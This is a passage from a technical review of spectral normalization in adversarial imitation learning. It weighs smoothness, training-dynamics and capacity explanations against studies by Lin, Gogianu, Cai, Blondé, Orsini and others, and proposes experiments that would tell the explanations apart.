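$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial W} = \frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\big(G - \kappa\,u_1v_1^\top\big), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\bar W_{ij}.$$

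In the earlier example of the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, if $G$ is the identity matrix, raising either diagonal entry of $\bar W$ would help the discriminator equally. Then $\kappa = 1 + 1/3$, and the gradient is diagonal with entries −0.11 and 0.33, so the optimizer lowers the large entry and raises the small one. Raising the large entry would not help, because dividing by the spectral norm always brings that entry back to 1.

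As always under spectral normalization, this gradient has no component along $W$ ($3 \times -0.11 + 1 \times 0.33 = 0$), so by Pythagoras' theorem a plain gradient step always makes $W$ longer. As $W$ grows, the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma(W)$, and a step of a given size also changes $\bar W$ less, so the step's effect on $\bar W$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma(W)^2$. The table shows this for a learning rate of 0.1 and a bracket of length 1. The last column is for Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, with its step also set to 0.1.

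| Spectral norm of $W$ | Gradient | Plain step in $W$ | Resulting change in $\bar W$ | Change in $\bar W$ with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

If the spectral norm grows in proportion to the length of $W$, which starts at 1, the norm doubles after about 750 steps of plain gradient descent and triples after about 4,000. By then each step changes the network a ninth as much as at the start. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning networks as an implicit schedule of falling learning rates. Such a schedule could well matter in imitation, where a very low discriminator learning rate can sometimes replace a regularizer.

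### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Lin and colleagues attribute the stability of spectrally normalized GANs to the size of the discriminator's weight gradients. These gradients can explode, so that one update destroys what the network has learned, or vanish, so that learning stalls.

For explosions, they prove a bound. The gradient for one layer's weights is the product of two signals: the input that reaches the layer on the forward pass, and the derivative that comes back to it from the output. Earlier layers can amplify the first by at most the product of their spectral norms, and later layers can amplify the second by at most the product of theirs. In a ReLU network without biases, then,

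$$\lVert \nabla_{W_t} f(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x \rVert \prod_{i \neq t} \sigma(W_i).$$

With four layers of spectral norm 3, the right side of the bound is $27\lVert x\rVert$. Normalization reduces it to $\lVert x\rVert$, and the bound for all $L$ layers together becomes $\sqrt{L}\,\lVert x\rVert$. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training without normalization, but adding it kept the gradients of all layers under the bound.

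Limiting the slope does not guarantee this bound. A network whose two layers have spectral norms of 100 and 0.01 has a slope of at most 1, so a gradient penalty would allow it, but the gradient for the second layer's weights can reach $100\lVert x\rVert$.

Lin and colleagues also prove that, among networks whose gradients follow this inverse pattern, the overall gradient is smallest when every layer has the same norm. But the theorem is about gradients with respect to the normalized matrices, while the optimizer updates the raw ones. In a ReLU network without biases, the output depends only on the product of the layers' target norms, so dividing that product differently among the layers would not change the raw gradients. Lin and colleagues bound the raw gradients at initialization and argue that the bound usually holds later because the raw spectral norms tend to grow.

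Gradients can vanish because very large weights push activations and losses into their flat ranges, or because very small weights shrink the signal at every layer. The unconstrained discriminator in the one-dimensional example had the first problem. Its logit on the expert's data was 5, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit, $1-D$, was 0.007. With $K=1$, the derivative at the expert's nearest point was 0.38. If the agent's data then moved to $x=2.2$, the unconstrained network's error signal there would be strong, but its tanh would be flat, so training could lower the whole plateau while hardly moving the step.

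For small weights, Lin and colleagues compare spectral normalization with LeCun initialization, a rule from 1998 for choosing a network's starting weights. A unit with $n$ independent inputs of variance 1 adds up $n$ products, so its output also has variance 1 if each weight has variance $1/n$. Their theorem concerns an $m$-by-$n$ matrix of independent random entries, symmetric around zero. After division by the spectral norm, each entry has variance at most

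$$\frac{1}{\max(m,n)} .$$

The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values. After normalization, no singular value exceeds 1, and an $m \times n$ matrix has at most $\min(m,n)$ of them, so the average squared entry is at most $\min(m,n)/(mn)$. For hidden layers of equal width, this bound equals the variance used in LeCun initialization.

But an upper bound on the variance can't stop a signal from vanishing, and the matching lower bound, for Gaussian entries, is smaller by a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. This gap matters because the loss compounds across layers. A large square matrix of random Gaussian entries stretches its top direction about twice as much as a typical vector, so normalization leaves the typical vector at about half its length. A ReLU then removes about half the remaining squared length. After two such layers the signal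 has about an eighth of its original length, and after seven, less than a thousandth. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives the right order of magnitude but not the right constant. It also covers only random weights, but they measured the variances during training and found that the upper bound held. Without normalization, the variances rose, the gradients fell and the images got worse.

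### Why stricter normalization did worse

The missing constant explains why dividing a convolution's weights by its exact norm works less well than Miyato and colleagues' shortcut of dividing by the norm of the rearranged kernel. The exact norm is at least as large, so dividing by it leaves smaller weights and weaker signals. Lin and colleagues suspected that this difference in scale alone caused the gap in performance. They multiplied every normalized matrix by a constant and repeated the training on CIFAR-10. With a constant of 1.75, the exact norm gave about the same Inception score, gradients and weight variances as the shortcut.

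Across seven convolutional layers, a factor of 1.75 raises the slope limit from 1 to about 50, so the tighter limit did not work better. This does not refute the smoothness account, because multiplying the weights changes both the slope limit and the gradients, and 1 may have been the wrong $K$.

Lin and colleagues then used their analysis to design a new method. LeCun's rule is based only on the forward pass. On the backward pass, each unit sums signals from the $m$ units it feeds, so the variance should be $1/m$. A later rule, Xavier initialization, uses $2/(n+m)$ as a compromise. Lin and colleagues' bidirectional normalization imitates Xavier initialization. It reshapes the convolution kernel into two matrices, one with a row for each output channel and one with a row for each input channel, and divides the weights by the average of the two spectral norms. The full method, bidirectional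 scaled spectral normalization, also multiplies the weights by a constant. The table gives the FID for each combination, where lower is better; CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 31.43 | 44.35 | 9.43 | 75.06 |
| Spectral, scaled | 29.31 | 43.52 | 8.50 | 73.21 |
| Bidirectional | 26.94 | 42.98 | 9.05 | 265.20 |
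| Bidirectional, scaled | 26.94 | 42.90 | 9.05 | 69.04 |

Bidirectional normalization with scaling beat ordinary spectral normalization on all four datasets, although scaling alone did better still on CelebA. Without scaling, bidirectional normalization failed on ImageNet because its gradients vanished. The scaled versions also required tuning the scale. Image quality peaked at two separate scales, and the theory could not predict the best value.

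For a fully connected discriminator, the bidirectional version is identical to ordinary spectral normalization, so only the scaling makes a difference, and that is equivalent to choosing $K$. Such networks often have just two hidden layers, so a signal that shrinks at each layer is also less of a problem. Lin and colleagues say that gradient control should not be the only reason spectral normalization succeeds, and they mention the perpendicular updates as another possible reason.

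### Changing only the optimizer

The most direct evidence against the smoothness explanation comes from agents that learn Atari games from the game score, with no discriminator. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied spectral normalization to the Q-network and then separated its effect on the function the network computes from its effect on the parameter updates.

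They tested two agents on 54 games. DQN learns the expected return of each action, and C51 learns a probability distribution over returns. They normalized only the layer before the output and kept the unnormalized agents' hyperparameters. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human performance is 100.

| Agent | Mean, plain | Mean, normalized | Median, plain | Median, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
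| DQN with Adam | 358 | 720 | 119 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 1,073 | 182 | 248 |
| DQN with RMSprop | 357 | 375 | 103 | 105 |

Normalized C51 beat the published scores of Rainbow (mean 855, median 227), an agent that adds several algorithmic improvements to C51. The last row is harder to explain by smoothness, because the same normalization of the same layer barely helped with RMSprop, an older adaptive optimizer.

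Gogianu and colleagues next measured smoothness in 2,400 agents on four miniature Atari games. For each agent, they recorded the largest gradient of the action values with respect to the state over 100,000 steps of play. Normalized networks were not generally smoother, because normalizing one layer leaves the others free to grow. Smoother networks did score slightly better, with rank correlations between gradient and score of −0.13 to −0.20 on three games and −0.45 on Space Invaders. A carefully tuned gradient penalty, which acts directly on the slope, made no difference at best and usually hurt performance. Normalizing every layer with a limit of 1 also hurt performance, but looser limits restored it. They point out that a game's true Q-function may well be steep. In Pong, for example, a small difference in the paddle's position can decide whether the player loses the point.

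They then built two optimizers that use the spectral norms but leave the network's function alone. The first, DIVGRAD, divides the gradients by the product $\rho$ of the chosen layers' spectral norms before passing them to Adam. Adam's step for a weight is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ is a running average of the gradient, $s$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing every gradient by $\rho$ divides both $v$ and $\sqrt{s}$ by $\rho$, and the step becomes

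$$\eta\,\frac{v}{\sqrt{s}+\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

The factor cancels everywhere except beside $\epsilon$. The second optimizer, MULEPS, therefore just multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\rho$.

In the Atari experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.0003125. With $\rho = 1$, a steady gradient of 0.001 produces a step of $0.76\eta$, and a steady gradient of 0.0001 produces a step of $0.24\eta$. With $\rho = 10$, the steps are $0.24\eta$ and $0.03\eta$. Both steps are smaller, and their ratio rises from about 3 to about 8, closer to the 10 that plain gradient descent would give. As the spectral norms grow during training, Adam gradually takes smaller steps and stops magnifying weak gradients.

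On the miniature games, both optimizers matched or exceeded the gains from spectral normalization. They also worked when $\rho$ included every hidden layer, a setting where training with spectral normalization failed. On a subset of the full Atari games, Gogianu and colleagues dropped the subtracted term from the gradient formula and saw no loss in performance, so the scaling seems to matter more than that term.

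This is strong evidence that spectral normalization can help a network without smoothing it, but it is less clear how far this applies to imitation. This line of work uses an unusually large $\epsilon$ for Adam, whose common default is $10^{-8}$. At that default, $\rho=10$ changes the steps above by about a tenth of a percent at most, so a discriminator trained with it would gain almost nothing from this mechanism. RMSprop also has an $\epsilon$, and Gogianu and colleagues don't explain why it behaves differently. Han and colleagues saw the reverse pattern in their imitation planner, where normalizing the discriminator seemed to help and normalizing the value network did not.

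A discriminator is also used differently from a Q-network in Atari. The Q-network has to predict returns accurately, so if the true returns are steep, a smooth prediction is wrong. The discriminator provides the reward used to train the policy, and its own training could go well while that reward is still too steep for the policy to learn from.

*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), a thesis that covers the same optimizer experiments, also applies the argument to GANs. It reports that normalizing the discriminator keeps training away from regions of the loss with very low or very high gradients, and that the effect depends on the optimizer's settings. This setting is closer to adversarial imitation, because a GAN's discriminator also learns from data that another network keeps changing.

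### Evidence from newer critics

More recent work, all of it outside imitation learning, treats the scale of the updates as a main cause of instability in critics, the networks that estimate future reward in reinforcement learning. But it draws the opposite conclusion about falling learning rates. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) fixes the length of the weights so that the effective learning rate does not fall, out of concern for plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its data change. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps this rate steady and suggests that doing so contributes to its results.

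*XQC* (2025) combines fixed-length weights, batch normalization (which rescales each layer's signals using statistics of the current batch) and a loss that treats value prediction as classification. The steepest and flattest directions of the loss surface differed by orders of magnitude less with batch normalization than with layer normalization. *FlashSAC* (2026), a method for robot control, limits the norms of weights, features and gradients. These methods change several things at once, so their success is better evidence that training dynamics matter in general than that any one mechanism works.

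*EasyPPO* (2026) comes closer to changing only the updates. It trains a critic for a language model and rescales the regression loss so that prompts with noisy returns no longer contribute much larger gradients than other prompts. The rescaling does not limit the critic's slope.

Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report a counterexample in *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*. They gave critics trainable activation functions, each a ratio of two polynomials. On simulated robot tasks, the outputs of some of these functions exploded. On a sweeping task, one learned function turned an input of 5 into an output of about 570, and the critics then greatly overestimated future rewards. Layer normalization kept the inputs near zero but did not help, because the activation itself had become too steep. With layer normalization, the function learned on the same task turned an input of 1 into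 138. Changing the formula to force the output back to zero for large inputs stopped the explosions.

Here, limiting the function worked after a standard way of steadying the signals had failed. The limit also reduced the gradients, so this result does not isolate the effect of smoothness either. Surdej and colleagues saw the explosions in continuous control but not in Atari. Most imitation benchmarks are continuous control tasks, which is a reason for caution about applying the Atari results of Gogianu and colleagues to imitation.

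### Capacity control

A third explanation is that spectral normalization helps when demonstrations are scarce. It limits the functions a flexible network can learn, so the discriminator is more likely to pick up differences between expert and policy behavior that hold beyond the sample.

*Imitation Learning from Pixel-Level Demonstrations by HashReward* (Cai, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reports the problem in GAIL trained on images. In the Atari game Q*bert, the agent's true score rose but the discriminator's reward did not, because the discriminator could still distinguish every agent sample from the expert's. The paper's method, HashReward, compresses each image into a short code of −1s and 1s before the discriminator sees it.

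Their theorem bounds how far the agent remains from the expert. The distance $d$ is the largest difference that any allowed discriminator can produce between its average output on the expert's trajectories and its average output on the agent's. With $m$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-p$,

$$d \le \text{(training and compression errors)} + 6c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2m}} + \frac{24BR}{m}\Big(1+\ln\frac{m}{3BR}\Big),$$

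provided that $m \ge 3BR$. The discriminator's outputs lie between $-c$ and $c$, $B$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the compressed demonstrations, and $R$ measures the network's capacity:

$$R = \sqrt{\ln(2M^2)}\;\prod_i s_i\rho_i\;\Big(\sum_i (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $M$ is the width of the widest layer, $s_i$ bounds the spectral norm of layer $i$, $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation, and $b_i$ bounds the distance between its weights and a fixed reference matrix. The first product is the usual layerwise bound on the slope. If the spectral norm of each of four layers falls from 3 to 1 and the $b_i$ shrink in proportion, $R$ falls by a factor of 81.

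The theorem proves that, given enough demonstrations, a discriminator from a class with small norms cannot badly overfit the particular sample. The experiments used 20 expert trajectories per task, far too few for the theorem to apply. Even a tiny discriminator might have three layers, at most 64 units wide, and read 64-digit codes. If every spectral norm is 1 and every reference matrix is zero, no $b_i$ can be below 1, so $R$ is at least 15.6. Even if each trajectory were a single state, $B$ would be $8\sqrt{m}$, and the condition $m \ge 3BR$ would require about 140,000 demonstrations. With 1,000 states per trajectory, it would require 140 million.

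Meeting the condition does not guarantee a useful bound. At exactly $m = 3BR$ the last term equals 8, but with $c = 1$ the distance can never exceed 2. In the single-state case, the last term drops below 2 only at about 31 million demonstrations. The middle term is also large, at 1.8 for 20 demonstrations and 95% confidence, regardless of the network.

A small $d$ can also mean that the discriminator is weak. Halving the discriminator's output halves $d$ for every policy, good or bad, so a tighter norm limit improves the guarantee partly by making it less informative. For this reason, Cai and colleagues require the class of discriminators to be rich enough.

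The HashReward experiments support the diagnosis of overfitting but do not test spectral normalization. In Boxing, HashReward scored 84.7, compared with 26.8 for GAIL and 95.7 for the expert. A version whose codes were trained only to reconstruct the image, not to distinguish expert from agent, scored 0.6. In Q*bert, that version's discriminator could no longer distinguish the two. Restricting the discriminator therefore helps only if it keeps the information that separates good behaviour from bad.

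### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The three accounts are hard to distinguish because dividing a network's weights by their spectral norms limits its slope, rescales its updates and reduces its capacity all at once. Four changes to an imitation algorithm would separate these effects.

| Change | If a smoother reward helps | If steadier training helps | If lower capacity helps |
|---|---|---|---|
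| Divide the discriminator's gradients by its spectral norms, without normalizing its weights | Little gain | Most of the gain | Little gain |
| Train an ordinary discriminator, but average its output over noisy copies of the input when computing rewards | Most of the gain | Little gain | Some gain |
| Normalize the weights, and also keep the raw matrices at a fixed length | The gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from falling step sizes | The gain remains |
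| Add many more demonstrations | The gain remains while the agent's data are far from the expert's | The gain remains | The gain shrinks |

The first change is DIVGRAD applied to a discriminator. Gogianu and colleagues tried it only on Q-networks, and Lin and colleagues worked only with GANs.

The second limits the slope without changing the rule that updates the discriminator. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ limits the slope to about 0.4 times the output's range divided by $\tau$. For the step from −5 to +5 in the one-dimensional example, noise of 0.5 would lower the steepest slope from 500 to about 8. Some improvement would also fit the capacity account, because averaging flattens spikes around memorized demonstrations.

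None of these changes fully isolates one effect. A discriminator with smaller updates may end up smoother after the same number of steps, and a smoother reward changes the policy, which changes the data for the next discriminator update. Each experiment would therefore have to record the discriminator's slope and effective step size alongside the agent's score.

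## Does off-policy imitation need a Lipschitz constraint, and is spectral normalization enough?

Most of the evidence on whether an off-policy imitator needs a limit on its discriminator's slope comes from two studies that disagree. Blondé and colleagues (2020) found that their agent learned almost nothing without a gradient penalty, and that spectral normalization could not replace it. Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained agents that imitated well on the same four locomotion tasks without any regularizer, and found that spectral normalization was one of the best regularizers on harder tasks.

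The second study is far larger, and it shows that not every off-policy imitator needs an explicit Lipschitz constraint. The discriminator's slope may still matter, because a discriminator can stay fairly smooth without an explicit constraint.

### One algorithm with and without the penalty

Blondé and colleagues ran SAM, the off-policy version of GAIL, on tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. Their off-policy comparisons covered one easy balancing task (the inverted double pendulum) and four tasks in which a simulated body has to move forward (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). The discriminator learned from at most 10 demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each. The researchers kept every 20th step, so the expert data came to at most about 500 state-action pairs.

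Each run lasted a fixed 12 or 48 hours and used 16 parallel workers, which gathered their own experience and averaged their gradients. Each setting had 5 runs with different base random seeds, which the paper describes as 80 effective seeds. But the 16 workers in a run share one set of network weights, so each setting produced only 5 trained agents.

The table summarizes the results on the four locomotion tasks. On the pendulum, the penalty made much less difference.

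| Discriminator | Result |
|---|---|
| No regularizer | Almost no reward |
| Spectral normalization | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalization and label smoothing | Considerably better, but far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Close to the expert |
| Gradient penalty and label smoothing | Hardly better than the penalty alone |

They concluded that the penalty was necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance, at least in their computational setting. A one-sided version, which penalizes only slopes above the target, worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from limiting steep slopes rather than preventing flat regions.

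On-policy GAIL did not need the penalty to reach peak performance on any of the five tasks. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah, sped it up on Hopper and Walker2d, and helped most on Humanoid, the hardest task. These results fit the theoretical argument that a rough reward does more harm when a network learns values from its own estimates. However, the on-policy and off-policy versions also differ in how they update the policy and explore with it, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

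Two alternatives to the usual discriminator also failed. Random expert distillation trains a network on the expert's data before the policy starts learning, then rewards the agent for behaviour that the network scores as similar to that data. This reward never changes, so it cannot overfit to the agent. The agent still stalled on every task, because once it was roughly similar to the expert, all its rewards were nearly the same. PUGAIL, the other alternative, treats the agent's data as a mixture of good and bad examples. On Hopper it levelled off at a return of about 1,000, compared with the expert's 4,112.

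### How often the slope limit held

A gradient penalty only encourages a small slope, so Blondé and colleagues also measured whether the discriminator complied. They scored each state-action pair that the agent visited during evaluation with

$$v(s,a) = \exp\Big(-\max\big(0,\ \lVert\nabla D(s,a)\rVert - 1\big)^2\Big).$$

The score is 1 if the slope of $D$ is at or below the target of 1. It falls to 0.37 at a slope of 2 and to 0.02 at a slope of 3.

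With the standard penalty, the score stayed close to 1, and with no penalty it was close to 0. Two variants that sample the penalty's points differently gave scores between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task. As the penalty's weight increased from 0.001 to 10 in factors of ten, the score rose in every environment, and it was 1 in all of them at a weight of 10.

Returns were low in settings with low scores and high in settings with high scores. They call this a strong correlation, but judged it by comparing learning curves and give no coefficient.

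Because the researchers set the penalty's weight themselves, the results are good evidence that a stronger penalty improved imitation in SAM. It is less certain that the smaller slope caused the improvement. A heavier penalty also makes the discriminator a less confident classifier and changes the gradients that train it. The score also covers only states the agent reached, and an agent that falls over immediately reaches different states from one that walks.

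The low scores show that the problem with the unregularized discriminator was its steepness on the agent's data. In the one-dimensional example of a step between two plateaus, $D$ is flat there, so the score would be 1. A score near 0 means that the slope of $D$ was around 3 or more. The logit is always at least four times as steep as $D$, so its slope must have been around 12 or more. Small changes in the agent's behaviour could therefore change the reward sharply.

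The same relation raises a problem for the claim that a slope limit is sufficient. If spectral normalization holds the logit's slope at 1 or below, the slope of $D$ is at most one quarter, and the score is 1 at every possible input. So if the normalization worked as intended, the agents that used it met the slope condition everywhere and still failed to imitate the expert. Their scores are missing from the comparison, which covers only the gradient penalties and the unregularized agent.

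One possible explanation is that the limit was too tight for the discriminator to reward good behaviour much more than bad. A penalty that allows $D$ a slope of 1 allows the logit a slope of at least 4, so spectral normalization with $K=1$ is at least four times stricter. Between two pairs half a unit apart, the penalty allows $D$ to rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises GAIL's reward by 1.10. Spectral normalization allows the logit to rise only from −0.25 to 0.25, which raises the reward by 0.25.

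The improvement from label smoothing is evidence against this explanation. Smoothing the expert's labels mainly restrains a discriminator whose logits on expert data would otherwise exceed about 2.9. If the slope limit had kept all the logits close to zero, smoothing should have made little difference. Repeating the experiment with a limit of $K=4$ or $K=10$ would show whether the original limit was too tight, but Blondé and colleagues describe only a version with weight norms close to 1.

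### A sweep over half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on 10 tasks. Five were locomotion tasks, the four above plus Humanoid. The other five used Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with demonstrations from a trained program and once with demonstrations from people. Every task had 11 demonstrations, again with only every 20th pair kept.

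They drew all the settings at random instead of changing one at a time. They first tried 12,083 configurations per task to remove clearly poor options. The main sweep then tried 25,334 configurations per task, all with off-policy algorithms, and varied 43 settings. It included seven regularizers and the option of using none, so each choice was tested on roughly 3,200 agents per task.

They evaluated each agent 10 times during training and averaged the returns, so the score favours agents that learn quickly. They then reported the 95th percentile of the scores for each regularizer. This is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations, because the chance that all 13 fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{13}$, or about one half.

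Spectral normalization had the best overall score. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly behind. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Both are standard in ordinary classifiers, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before.

Spectral normalization had an advantage in this comparison because it had no settings to tune. Its norm was always set to 1, whereas dropout had 12 combinations of rates and the gradient penalty had 6 combinations of target and weight, so a random draw could give those methods poor settings. But the ranking stayed the same when every method was compared at its best settings.

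They also trained 30 agents with each regularizer, using the best value found for each setting across all the tasks. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, regularizers gave little or no improvement, and agents without one did very well. SAM had barely learned these four tasks without a gradient penalty. Regularization mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several methods usually did about equally well.

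PUGAIL did better than spectral normalization on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Its best version assumes that 70% of the agent's data is expert-like, so the discriminator is trained less strongly to reject everything the agent does. This may suit human data, which the agent cannot match exactly. For example, the people could take as long as they needed, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps.

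The score on the human tasks measures success at the task rather than closeness of imitation, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the demonstrators' average. The best hammer agent in the main sweep scored 5.55. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the human hammer demonstrations were failures, and a faithful copy of those would score badly. PUGAIL's lead shows that it hammered and opened doors better, but it may not have imitated the demonstrators more closely.

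### Learning rate and input scaling

The benefit of a regularizer depended strongly on the discriminator's learning rate. With no regularizer, Orsini and colleagues got the best results at a rate of $10^{-6}$, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the reinforcement learning algorithm. PUGAIL and an entropy bonus, which rewards the discriminator for being uncertain, also worked best at that rate. Results were much less sensitive to the learning rate with spectral normalization, the gradient penalty, dropout, weight decay or mixup (which trains on blends of expert and agent data), and they recommend $3\times10^{-5}$ for these.

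They suspect that a very low learning rate itself acts as a regularizer. The size of the updates supports this. They trained the discriminator with Adam, which usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. At $10^{-6}$, a weight needs at least 100,000 steps to move by 0.1, but at $3\times10^{-4}$, the highest rate in the sweep, it can move that far in about 330. When the discriminator changes slowly, it is less able to form a steep step around the latest data, and the policy has more time to respond to each version of the reward.

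Part of spectral normalization's lead over no regularizer comes from the learning rates in the sweep. Only one of the six was $10^{-6}$, so most unregularized agents trained with a discriminator that changed too quickly. An experimenter who removes the regularizer without changing the learning rate may also be measuring the effect of a learning rate that is too high.

In some environments, most visibly Ant, the regularizer's effect also depended on input scaling. Dividing each state variable by its standard deviation loosens the slope limit on variables that barely change. Orsini and colleagues never divide by less than 0.001, so a limit of 1 on the scaled input can become as much as 1,000 on the original input. To make the final comparison fairer, they chose the best learning rate and input scaling separately for each regularizer and environment.

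The activation function also changes the slope limit, so agents in the sweep that used spectral normalization did not all have the same limit. The sweep included sigmoid activations, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. With one hidden layer and a norm of 1 for both weight matrices, the logit's slope is at most 0.25 for sigmoid and 1 for ReLU.

### Do dropout and weight decay limit the slope as well?

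Blondé and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that the two sets of results are complementary, because dropout, weight decay and mixup also encourage a small slope, though less directly. On this view, the sweep compared explicit slope limits with implicit ones, so it is not surprising that both worked.

For weight decay, the argument holds up well. The best decay coefficient in the sweep was 10, far above the usual values in supervised learning. At each step, Adam can increase a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, while decay reduces it by $10\eta$ times its current size. The two balance when the weight reaches 0.1, so in the long run few weights can be much larger than that. The best discriminator had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. On Hopper, which has 14 inputs, the spectral norms of its two weight matrices can then be at most

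$$0.1\sqrt{14\times 64} \approx 3.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\sqrt{64} = 0.8,$$

which limits the logit's slope to about 2.4. The same calculation gives about 13 for Humanoid, with its 393 inputs. These limits are approximate, since Adam's steps can occasionally be larger, but strong weight decay clearly did restrict the slope.

The argument is weaker for dropout. Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropping a fraction $r$ of the units multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$. With the best rates in the sweep, 50% of inputs and 75% of hidden units, this would reduce the bound by a factor of 8. But common implementations multiply the remaining units by $1/(1-r)$ to keep the average signal the same, which cancels the reduction. The weights can also grow to compensate. Dropout may still make the function smoother by preventing the network from relying on a few inputs, but the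 $1-r$ factor does not guarantee it.

The reply also omits the most direct evidence against the original claim, the unregularized agents that did well on four tasks. Their low learning rate may have kept the discriminator smooth, but treating that as an implicit slope limit risks making the claim unfalsifiable. Almost anything that restrains a network could qualify, and then every successful agent would count as evidence that a slope limit is necessary.

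An off-policy imitator does not need an explicit Lipschitz constraint, because the unregularized agents succeed without one. Whether the discriminator must still have a small slope where the agent acts, even without an explicit constraint, is an open question. This can be tested by measuring the slope. If agents imitate well with a discriminator as steep as the one in SAM's failed runs, then a small slope is not necessary. Orsini and colleagues compared returns, not slopes, so their results cannot settle the question.

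### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used similar amounts of expert data, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | One base configuration, changed a little at a time | 25,334 random configurations per task in the main sweep |
| Policy learning | SAM, with a deterministic policy | SAC, TD3 and D4PG in the main sweep |
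| Length of a run | 12 or 48 hours | A fixed number of steps |
| Agents per setting | 5 | 30 in the final comparison |
| Gradient penalty acts on | The probability $D$ | The logit $f$ |
| Result on the four shared tasks | Penalty needed | No regularizer needed |

Using a single configuration is probably the most important difference. Orsini and colleagues warn that changing one setting while holding related ones fixed can mislead, and their main example is the discriminator's learning rate. The learning rate could also explain why PUGAIL failed in the earlier experiments and did well in the later ones. PUGAIL and the unregularized discriminator both need a very low rate, so both would probably fail if SAM's discriminator learned much faster than that. But this does not explain why spectral normalization failed with SAM, because it was fairly insensitive to the learning rate in the sweep.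 A badly chosen $K$ or a difference in input scaling is a more likely cause.

The time limit cannot explain the benefit of the gradient penalty. The penalty needs extra computation, so an agent without it can take more training steps in the same 12 hours, yet the unregularized agent still performed worse.

The choice of algorithm could matter, but the evidence is mixed. SAC, which Orsini and colleagues used for the final comparison, trains a stochastic policy and rewards it for staying random, so a narrow spike in the reward should attract it less than it attracts SAM's deterministic policy. But TD3 also has a deterministic policy and shares two techniques with SAM, and it did about as well as SAC in the initial sweep.

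The discount factor may also have helped. A lower discount factor can limit how much a rough reward affects the values of earlier states, although it doesn't make the reward smoother. The best configuration used $\gamma = 0.97$, at which a spike of 5 in the reward adds only 0.24 to the value a hundred steps earlier, compared with 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

One limitation of the large sweep, for someone choosing a method, is that the best configurations were selected by their true returns, which aren't available in a real imitation problem. Most random configurations were poor. In the initial sweep, only one in ten reached 18% of the expert's score on Ant by the end of training, and even in the main sweep, only one in ten reached 51% on Humanoid. An unregularized discriminator can therefore work well after this kind of tuning but still be risky without it. Spectral normalization tolerates different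 learning rates, which is a practical advantage even on tasks where normalization isn't strictly necessary.

### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

The more recent tests are much narrower. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) reports the clearest result in favour of spectral normalization. Its method learns a reward with two networks, a prior and a predictor, instead of the usual classifier. Removing spectral normalization from both made training fail completely. The experiment used four random seeds, and the method's ablations totalled 92 training runs.

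This result shows that spectral normalization can be essential to a particular algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about GAIL. Removing the normalization changes the size of both networks' outputs as well as their slopes, and either change could make the reward unusable. The method's reward networks also train at a learning rate of 0.001, which is 1,000 times the best rate for an unregularized discriminator in the 2021 sweep, although the best rate may differ for such a different reward. Testing the unnormalized version at lower learning rates would show whether it needs a slope limit or only slower training.

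Spectral normalization was not sufficient for that method either. Learning failed with a version of squared error as the loss, but a different loss made training stable. GAIL with a spectrally normalized discriminator also did poorly in the arcade-game experiments of Chirra and colleagues, while their own reward formula did far better with the same regularizer.

In robotics, the evidence for spectral normalization is mostly informal. Han and colleagues report only that it appeared to help their imitation planner. They also tried a penalty on the size of the weights. They left this penalty out of all their simulation results but used it for the real robot car, where it seemed to steady training and make it easier to choose a reliable model. A weight penalty can also restrict the network's slope, so the real-world result can't be attributed to spectral normalization alone.

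Stable training alone does not show that a method works. On *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robotics benchmark based on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball, GAIL trained steadily but the agent played badly. Several measures helped keep training steady, including pausing the discriminator when it became too accurate. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of pure guessing, and its accuracy was 55 to 60%.

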